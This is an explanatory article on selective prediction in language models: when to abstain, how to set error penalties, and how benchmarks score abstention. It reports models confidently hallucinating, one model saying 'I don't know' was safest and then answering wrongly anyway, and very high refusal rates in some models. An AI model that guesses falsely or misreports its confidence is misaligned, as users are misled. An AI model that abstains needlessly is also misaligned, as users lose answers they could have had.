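# Designing AI systems to prefer reliability over output volume under resource constraints

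## What it means to answer less and be right more often

Selective prediction means letting an AI system leave some questions unanswered so that the answers it does give are right more often. The idea goes back to the 1950s. It has become more pressing with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because they produce a fluent answer to almost any question, even when they have no basis for one.

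Suppose a small language model runs on a phone with no connection to a larger model, and its owner asks it 100 factual questions. If it answers all of them, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and the owner can't tell from the wording which are wrong. If the software instead shows an answer only when the model's estimated chance of being right is above 60%, the owner gets 50 answers, 45 of them right, and sees "I don't know" for the other 50 questions. The owner loses 15 right answers but avoids 35 wrong ones. That is worse for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, but better for questions about medicine doses, although 5 wrong answers may still be too many.

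### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 5 of those wrong has 50% coverage and 10% risk. Abstention is declining to answer because the answer would probably be wrong or because the question has no answer. For example, a system might say "I don't know" when asked who founded an obscure village school. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) write the two measures as formulas in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. With C right and E wrong answers to N questions, coverage is (C + E)/N and risk is E/(C + E). Risk counts only answered questions, so 10% risk at 50% coverage means errors on 5% of all questions. A system that never answers has zero coverage and undefined risk, because the risk formula would divide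 by zero.

The confidence threshold is the estimated probability of being right above which the system answers. At five settings of it, the phone's results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Confidence threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 30% | 75 | 21 | 28% |
| 60% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 90% | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| 97% | 10 | 0 | 0% |

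Plotting the five rows with coverage on one axis and risk on the other gives a risk–coverage curve, whose slope varies a good deal. Going from 100 answers to 75 removes 19 wrong answers and 6 right ones, while going from 50 to 25 removes only 4 wrong answers and 21 right ones.

The designer must still choose a point, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes three ways to do so. The designer can assign penalties to errors and abstentions and pick the point with the lowest total penalty, cap the risk and answer as much as the cap allows, or set a minimum coverage and keep the risk as low as possible. On the phone, capping the risk at 10% gives 50 answers, while requiring at least 75 answers raises the risk to 28%.

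### Calibration and discrimination

All of this depends on the confidence score used to sort the questions. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the answers it rates at 70% should be right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Only the order matters, so a model that gives a right answer 80% and a wrong one 40% has separated them correctly, whether or not those figures are calibrated. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

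A score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can separate them without being well calibrated. The phone model gets 60 of 100 questions right, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it attached 60% to every answer. But no threshold could then separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and answering a random half of the questions would still produce about 20 errors. A model that attached 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 97% would remove every error. But the 95% would badly mislead a user who took it at face value.

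Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that it is easier to get a model to attempt the right number of problems than to attempt the right ones. They trained small models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One trained version of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems. It could solve 81.8% of them, counting a problem as solvable if at least one of five tries succeeded. Yet its decision was correct on only 79.0% of the problems, less than the 81.8% it would have scored by attempting everything. Another version, rewarded in training for each correct decision, decided correctly on 87.8%.

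Recalibrating a confidence score rescales it so that a score of 70% means a 70% chance of being right. This doesn't change the order of the questions, so the risk–coverage curve stays the same and only the thresholds along it change. To move the curve, a designer needs a better way of telling right answers from wrong ones. Terven and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. They screened the same answers in two ways, once with the model's own calibrated confidence and once with an add-on trained on 8,000 graded answers. With the add-on, average coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. A gain on both usually means that the curve has moved. On a second set of questions, from a source the add-on had not trained on, it still beat the calibrated confidence but scored below a system that always abstains.

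### Capability limits and compute limits

The phone model may be wrong because it lacks the knowledge or because it had too little processing time, and the remedy differs.

A model's size and training set its capability limit, the ceiling on what it knows or can do. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured this limit for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the source text up to just before the fact and checked whether the model could supply what came next. A model that fails with this much help has probably not stored the fact. By this measure, Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had stored 15% of the facts, and the one with 27 billion had stored 77%. The much stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98%.

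Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but a longer chain cannot fill gaps in what the model knows. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) gives a mathematical reason. Everything a model writes while reasoning comes from its fixed parameters, so the writing can hold no more information about the true answer than the parameters do. If there are m equally likely answers and the trained model holds I units of information about the correct one, the chance of failing to give it is at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log m, however long the model reasons. For a birthday that never appeared in training, I is 0 and m is 365, so the model fails at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time.

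The same authors tested GPT-5 mini on hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning did not change accuracy and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. The extra errors in such cases tend to come from questions the model had previously declined to answer. On a test of short factual questions, longer reasoning led gpt-oss-20b, an open model, to answer more questions without increasing its knowledge, and 95.0% of its new errors came from questions it had previously declined.

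Reasoning does help when a model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times. This raised accuracy on a set of hard factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, apparently because the filler gave the model more processing steps before the answer. Real reasoning raised accuracy further by bringing up related facts that led to the right one, although false facts along the way made a false answer more likely. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed for it, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those it had not stored. The results are compatible if some reasoning is enough to retrieve most of the facts that can be retrieved. Gekhman and colleagues found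 that the benefit of their filler text peaked at around 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and then declined, and Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that turning reasoning on can help even where extending it does not.

A compute limit caps the processing, time or money available for each answer or for the whole workload. Suppose the phone's battery lets the model generate 20,000 tokens for the 100 questions. The model can spend 200 tokens on each question, or spend 1,000 on each of 20 questions and skip the other 80. If the questions are puzzles that reward careful work, the second plan may give fewer but far better answers. If they ask for facts that the model never stored, the extra 800 tokens don't help, and the remedy is to abstain, search or pass the question to a larger model. Abstaining early also frees tokens for other questions, though deciding whether to try uses tokens too. Yang and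 colleagues counted about 151 per problem for this decision in the Qwen3-4B experiment on mathematics.

### What does not count as abstention

A refusal on grounds of harm can read exactly like an abstention for lack of knowledge. A chatbot might decline to give a fictional person's phone number because there is none, and decline to give a real private person's number even though it may well have it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 sets of matched prompts with contrasts like this to compare the two types of refusal in the internal activity of six models. For each type, it measures the average difference in activity between prompts that call for refusal and near-identical ones that do not. The two differences pointed in largely the same direction, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed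 most (1 would mean the same direction). Features specific to each type emerged mainly in the later layers.

The overlap suggests that training for one kind of refusal may disturb the other. Models that received safety training first and knowledge training second lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order avoided this. Anyone measuring reliability should count the two kinds of refusal separately, because a refusal on grounds of harm doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

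A hedged answer is still an answer. "Probably 1987, but I'm not certain" is wrong if the true year is 1978. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, uses a broader definition of abstention that includes expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm, and it treats an answer with a disclaimer as partial abstention. It excludes replies that ignore or reframe the question, which it classes as failures to follow instructions. The broader definition suits a survey, but a narrower one that counts hedged replies as answers works better for counting errors, since the user who reads the hedge still leaves with a date.

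A system may also fail to answer because of a fault. In *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, a post on Apple's developer site, a programmer describes asking the on-device model to extract the time from "Go to gym at 7PM". The software returned a warning about possibly unsafe content, but the underlying error was that the safety filter was missing a file. A count based only on the top-level message would have included this as a harm refusal. Other faults are easier to spot. Apple's *LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.exceededContextWindowSize(_:)*, for example, is a distinct error for text that exceeds what the model can take in at once. Terven and colleagues count empty and cut-off outputs as errors when a model answers directly, which prevents a broken system from being mistaken for a careful one.

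### From the reject option to language models

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the classic rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. The rule finds the most probable label for an item and rejects the item if that label's probability is below a fixed threshold. If the system has the true probabilities, no other rule rejects fewer items at the same error rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Language models only estimate these probabilities, so this weakness applies to them too.

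*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to answer. The input may be ambiguous, such as a scrawled digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, or novel, such as a letter given to a model trained only on digits. A confidence score that detects ambiguity can miss novelty, because a model may assign high confidence to its answers on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

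El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, formally defined coverage and risk for such systems and asked how far risk could fall. They assumed clean data and a learner whose set of candidate rules includes the correct one. Such a learner can reach zero risk by answering only where all the rules that fit its training data agree. If the set of rules is finite, the share of rejected items shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If the set is infinite, this guarantee about rejections can fail. Even when the rules simply separate the data with a straight line, a learner held to zero risk must in some cases reject everything. Very low risk can therefore require giving up nearly all coverage, even under assumptions much more favorable than the conditions a chatbot faces.

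Language models widened the problem because they write free-text answers to questions that may be faulty. Wen and colleagues organise the research around whether the question can be answered, whether the model is confident enough to answer it, and whether it should answer given human values. Each of the three gets a score. The system abstains completely if any score is zero, and otherwise the designer chooses how to combine them. Doubts about the question or the model are reasons to abstain in the narrower sense, while harm is a reason to refuse.

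### The designer's decisions

The designer of the phone system must first weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of no answer, because that comparison determines how often the system should answer. The designer then needs a way to distinguish a more reliable system from one that only answers less. The next requirements are a source of confidence scores and a way to make the system abstain, whether through the prompt, a threshold on the score or training. If the model is small, the designer must also plan for the many facts it lacks.

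Designers have to choose whether to use the compute budget for more answers or better ones. When the system remains unsure, a shorter or less specific answer may be better than none. Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can also succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. Finally, designers have to judge how many unanswered questions users will tolerate, and for which questions "I don't know" would be a mistake.

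## Setting the cost of a wrong answer against the cost of no answer

With no confidence threshold, the phone in the earlier example gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. With a threshold of 97%, it gives 10 right answers and no wrong ones. To choose between such settings, the designer must decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The usual approach counts a right answer as 1 and an abstention as 0, and subtracts a penalty, λ (lambda), for each wrong answer. If λ is 3, one wrong answer cancels out three right ones.

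### The decision rule

Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Answering gains 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever p(1 + λ) is larger than λ. Dividing both sides by 1 + λ gives the rule:

answer if p > λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of λ = 3, the threshold is 75%. Answering has an expected gain of 0.2 at 80% confidence and an expected loss of 0.2 at 70%. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 9 gives 90%, and a penalty of 99 gives 99%. The penalty for a given threshold t is λ = t/(1 − t).

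On the phone, raising the threshold from 60% to 90% gives up 21 right answers to avoid 4 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is above 21/4, or 5.25. Raising it from 30% to 60% gives up 9 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if λ is above 0.56. Of the five settings in the table, 60% is the best for any λ between 0.56 and 5.25. A designer who is unsure whether avoiding an error is worth one right answer or five would choose 60% in either case.

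Terven and colleagues scale the same rule differently. At a threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ. Dividing both by 1 − τ gives 1 and −τ/(1 − τ) again, so the decisions don't change. Their version keeps every score between −1 and 1, which helps when averaging results over several thresholds, because a few 99-point penalties would otherwise dominate the average. They also point out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model's confidence is accurate. With λ = 3, a model that is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time has a predicted gain of 0.2 per question but an average loss of 0.6.

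### When abstaining has a value of its own

An abstention can leave the user worse off than before, or better off. Let a be its value on the same scale. Answering is now better when p(1 + λ) − λ is greater than a, and the rule becomes:

answer if p > (λ + a)/(1 + λ)

With λ still at 3, the threshold is 75% if an abstention makes no difference to the user (a = 0). A hiker with no signal might ask the phone which of two mushrooms is poisonous, and have to eat something either way. Nobody else can help, so a might be −1, which lowers the threshold to 2/4, or 50%. If the phone can instead pass the question to an expert, who will probably get it right after some delay, a might be 0.2, which raises the threshold to 3.2/4, or 80%.

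A wrong answer is equally harmful in all three cases, and only the consequences of not answering differ. At the extremes, a system should always answer if abstaining is as bad as being wrong, and never answer if abstaining is as good as being right.

A designer can also combine λ and *a* into a single adjusted penalty, (λ + *a*)/(1 − *a*), and go back to the simpler rule. The adjusted penalty is 1 in the hiker's case and 4 in the expert's. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses this conversion to compare its penalties with those of a study that fixed λ at 1 and varied the value of abstaining.

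### Finding λ in practice

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) expresses the costs in dollars. It assigns each query a processing cost and sets separate prices for delay, errors and abstentions. The price of an error is the amount of money that the organisation running the system would consider just enough to compensate for it.

Suppose a company's support chatbot passes the questions it can't answer to an employee, at a cost of $10 each, and a wrong answer costs the company $40 in refunds and repeat calls. If the chatbot's answer has probability p of being right, answering costs $40 × (1 − p) on average and abstaining costs $10, so it should answer when p is above 75%. This is the rule with λ = 3, because a wrong answer costs $30 more than abstaining and a right answer costs $10 less. If the employee's time cost $20 per question, the threshold would be 50%, and at $8 it would be 80%. The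 designer can set the threshold from these two costs without estimating what a right answer is worth.

The $40 covers only what the company loses. A customer who misses a flight because of a wrong answer may lose far more, and unless a law or contract makes the company pay for that, its figure for λ will be too low from the customer's point of view. A company that fears bad publicity may instead set λ higher than its customers would, so they wait for an employee to confirm things the chatbot had right.

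An error also costs less if someone notices it in time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that plausible citations, mostly correct summaries and confident wrong answers slip past users, and warns that people may stop checking if AI is right often enough. A more accurate system may therefore need a stricter threshold than the system it replaced. Suppose an error costs 0.5 if the user catches it and 20 if not. If users catch nine in ten errors, the average cost of an error, λ, is 2.45 and the threshold is 71%. If the system improves and users relax until they catch only half, λ rises to 10.25 and the threshold should rise to 91%.

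Whether the user can undo an error matters in much the same way. A wrong file name in a draft email takes seconds to fix, while the same mistake in a command that deletes files could destroy a week's work. One system can use a different λ for each kind of request.

Checking is harder to account for, because users must check right answers as well as wrong ones. Mohamadi and colleagues include it in λ, and note that checking takes milliseconds for trivia and hours for a formal proof. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing models by the cost of getting one correct result, suggests adding an expert reviewer's labour to the cost of each attempt. Counting it on every attempt fits better when someone reviews every answer. If each check subtracts k, answering has an expected value of p(1 + λ) − λ − k, and the threshold is (λ + k)/(1 + λ), which is the same threshold that a bonus of k for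 abstaining would give.

If the check catches every error before it does harm, λ drops to 0 and the threshold is k. For a programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests, k is perhaps 0.01, so the programmer should let the model try anything it has more than a 1% chance of getting right. A lawyer who needs an hour to verify each citation has a higher k and should set a higher threshold.

As rough guidance, Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and 99%. The exact value of λ matters little when λ is large. Doubling it from 50 to 100 raises the threshold only from 98% to 99%, and a designer would need more than a thousand graded answers to tell whether answers scored at 99% are right 99% of the time or 98%.

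### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right. This amounts to setting both λ and a to 0. The threshold is then also 0, so a guess can gain a point but can't lose one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every reply scores 1 or 0 and "I don't know" always scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key.

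"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade replies as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies from 1 to 10. Its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains a hallucination (a plausible false statement presented as fact). There are exceptions outside this group, such as AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that subtracts points for wrong answers.

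*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four benchmarks and distinguishes between multiple-choice and open questions. Even random guessing scores better on average than abstaining on a multiple-choice test. A blind guess on an open question is almost never right, so guessing helps there only if the model has some information about the answer.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which each reply is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares the SimpleQA results of two models that are now well out of date. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right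 and got 75% wrong.

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 to 22. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses λ points, the scores become 24 − 75λ for o4-mini and 22 − 26λ for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher when λ exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. So o4-mini is the better choice only if the benefit of one right answer outweighs the harm of about 25 wrong ones.

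| Error penalty λ | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −13.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The table also shows that gpt-5-thinking-mini was far from reliable. It was wrong on 26 of every 48 questions it answered, a risk of 54%, and a system that never answers scores higher once λ is above 0.85. The results also depend on how abstentions are scored. If each abstention scores −1, as in the hiker example, o4-mini stays ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini until λ reaches about 1.08.

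### Facts that appear once in training

Accuracy scores can explain why models keep guessing. To explain where the false statements come from, Kalai and colleagues look at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

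Their argument compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half random errors, and sort it by the probability that the model assigns to each, with a cut-off at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A model that sorts this pile badly will also write errors of its own. The bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

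Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures miscalibration. When the question asks for someone's birthday, "I don't know" and the true date are valid and the other 364 dates are errors, so |V|/|E| is tiny. δ also tends to be small, because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities, and pretraining continues until no such easy improvements remain.

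Models seldom misspell words because spelling has patterns to learn, but birthdays have no such patterns. A model that never read a person's birthday can't distinguish the true date from the other 364, so it makes errors. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, using an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

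The full theorem subtracts a few corrections from that figure, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucination is unavoidable. A program that used a fixed table of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would imitate the training text very poorly, and pretraining rewards imitation.

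Some errors have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate tries. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found the one D.

Post-training, which follows pretraining and shapes the model into an assistant, could teach it to abstain where it lacks knowledge. Kalai and colleagues argue that this mostly fails because developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. Their proof covers only the best strategy for taking such a test, so it can't establish how strongly benchmarks influence developers.

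In one common form of post-training, a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only a matching number earns a reward, so the model gets 0 whether it declines or answers wrongly, and it has no reason to decline. Post-training on human ratings adds a second pressure to answer, since raters may find "I don't know" unhelpful.

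Yet some developers have trained very cautious models even though leaderboards that score only accuracy penalize caution. *SimpleQA Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives many models' results on a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA that Google cleaned up. With no instruction about guessing, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

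### Tests that state the penalty

Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests would help much while the best-known benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They want those benchmarks to be "open-rubric", with the scoring rule included in each question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3.) Mathematics competitions and university entrance exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

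Stating the penalty for a wrong answer makes the test fairer. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often ranks higher when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains ranks higher when it is low. If the penalty is stated, one model can adapt and do best at every level, so the exact penalty matters less. Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the user. Running the same questions at several penalty levels also shows whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testing it doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

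In 2026, *Nature* published a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*, which includes an experiment on how instructions change abstention. According to the notes released with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the researchers asked four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different abstention instructions. They graded the replies with SimpleQA's grading prompt and tested the differences by resampling the results. Because the models and questions stayed the same, any systematic difference in abstention must come from the instructions.

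Epoch ran a similar comparison with the opposite aim, which was to measure what models can answer when caution doesn't hold them back. It tried nine instructions, and the question with no instruction, on 12 models. Since August 2026, the prompt in its version of the test has described the test as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. The models that Epoch retested declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%. This is an open rubric with λ set to 0. It makes accuracy scores easier to compare, but the results no longer show whether a model would decline questions it is likely to get wrong.

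Models seem to respond less readily to being told that errors are heavily penalized. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "I don't know" option and stated a penalty for wrong answers of 1, 5, 25 or 100, or mentioned no penalty. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, the models never abstained in about 70,000 replies, and they got between 6% and 36% of the answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a model that gets 6% wrong loses 600 points per 100 questions and earns at most 94, so it should have abstained on nearly every question.

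On one GSM8K problem, DeepSeek-V3 called the question ambiguous, mentioned the 5-point penalty and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then gave a wrong number anyway.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that favours any answer over none. Their results on GPQA's harder questions suggest a milder conclusion, since GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100, while the rate for DeepSeek's chat model rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. The prompt's instruction to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward" may also have discouraged abstention.

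*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several experiments of this kind. In one, an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. In another, models abstained more as the penalty grew but still didn't make the choices that would have scored highest. They did better when the experimenters split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

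So an open-rubric test can reveal that a model ignores the stakes, but showing the model the rubric doesn't fix the problem. A fix would have to come from developers who train for the new scores, or from methods such as *I-CALM* (2026), which encourages abstention when the question is asked, without changing the model. Vempala (2025), in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, presents scoring with an error penalty as a way to eliminate hallucinations. That would require a model that can tell which of its answers are false, and no scoring rule guarantees that ability.

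In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Xing calls that figure a conservative estimate based on the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, but it is doubtful. Their analysis discusses the share of facts that appear once in training data, and their 20% figure for birthdays is hypothetical. People ask about famous facts much more often than obscure ones, and large models rarely get famous facts wrong.

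Xing's point about incentives is stronger. A company loses money when a user leaves, while the user suffers most of the harm from a wrong answer, so the company has reason to choose a low λ. An open-rubric test would not prevent this, because the company doesn't have to use the test's threshold in its product. A chatbot maker could set λ at 0.25 for casual questions, so that the system answers whenever it is more than 20% sure, and still use a λ of 9 for questions about medicines.

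## Measuring whether a system is more reliable or only answers less

A chatbot that starts to abstain will give fewer wrong answers even if it skips questions at random. If the phone from the earlier example hid half of its answers at random, it would show about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. That is half as many errors as before, but each answer shown would still be 40% likely to be wrong. The 60% confidence threshold also leaves 50 answers, but only 5 of them are wrong.

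### What single scores leave out

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of all questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right.

| | Cautious model | Bolder model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Risk | 1% | 10% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
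| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |

The bolder model scores better on accuracy (the third row), and the cautious one scores better on what many studies call the hallucination rate (the last row). Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. The bolder model might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only the 5% of answers in which it was most confident.

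Abstentions count as wrong answers in accuracy but as right answers in the table's hallucination rate, so hiding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate.

If the score is right answers minus wrong answers, an abstention counts as zero, halfway between the two. The coin toss then lowers the phone's score from 20 to 10, as it should. But a model with more wrong answers than right ones can still raise its score by abstaining at random. On SimpleQA, hiding a random half of o4-mini's answers would raise its score from −51 to about −25.

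Some studies report accuracy on answered questions only, which is one minus risk. Withholding answers at random doesn't change this figure on average, but a system that answers one easy question correctly and skips the other 99 scores 100%.

### The area under the curve

For a system with an adjustable threshold, the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, reduces the whole curve to one number:

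AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

Here r(c) is the risk at coverage c. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Joining the phone's five settings with straight lines gives an AURC of about 15%. If the phone ranked its answers at random, the risk would be 40% at every coverage, so AURC would also be 40%. If it ranked all 60 right answers above all 40 wrong ones, AURC would be about 9%.

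AURC works well for comparing several confidence scores on the same set of answers, but it is harder to interpret across different models because it also rewards accuracy. A model that gets 90% of questions right and ranks its answers at random has an AURC of 10%, nearly as good as that of the phone with perfect ranking. When Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy alone, AURC improved in 28 of 36 cases, but in many of those the confidence score became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AURC also gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels too low for a practical chatbot.

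### Risk at matched coverage

Many systems have no threshold to adjust. A model trained to say "I don't know" abstains at whatever rate the training produced, so testing it gives one point rather than a curve. To compare it with a system that has a threshold, the tester measures the share of questions the model answers, sets the other system's threshold to answer the same share, and compares their error rates, a measure called risk at matched coverage.

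Zhang and colleagues compared risk at the same answer rate to test TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 72.7% of a set of trivia questions with a risk of 16.2%. When the researchers set a confidence threshold so that the untrained version also answered 72.7%, its risk was 22.1%. Because both versions answered the same share of questions, the lower risk shows that TruthRL made the model more reliable rather than only making it answer less.

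The improvement could have come from knowing more answers or from choosing better which ones to withhold. At a fixed coverage there is no third source, and Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's risk when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of errors the new system corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, all divided by the number of questions it answers. G_dis is the share of the new system's abstentions that are on questions the original model got wrong.

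At the 60% threshold, the phone abstains on 50 questions and would have got 35 of them wrong, so G_dis is 70%. The threshold doesn't change any answers, so G_ans is 0. The formula gives 0.4/0.5 − 0 − 1 × 0.7 = 0.1, which matches the 10% risk in the phone's table. With the coin toss, G_dis is only 40% and the risk stays at 40%.

Across nine combinations of model and question set, G_dis averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for a threshold on a good confidence score. TruthRL's advantage over that threshold therefore came from better answers, and its G_ans averaged about 5%. Because of this finding, Zhang and colleagues proposed TAPS, which trains a model only for accuracy and leaves abstention to a threshold.

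Matching is imprecise when coverage is low. The cautious model in the first example answers 50 of 1,000 questions, so a single error gives a measured risk of 2%, and 50 answers are too few to tell whether the true risk is 1% or 3%. If neither system has a threshold, matching is impossible. One system is then clearly better only if it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and otherwise the choice depends on λ.

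### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge that gives credit for abstaining. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it on current models and publishes the results. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones, and the team used results from many models to keep the set difficult.

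Models answer from memory, without search or other tools, under instructions to be clear when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

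With *c* correct replies, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, the two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

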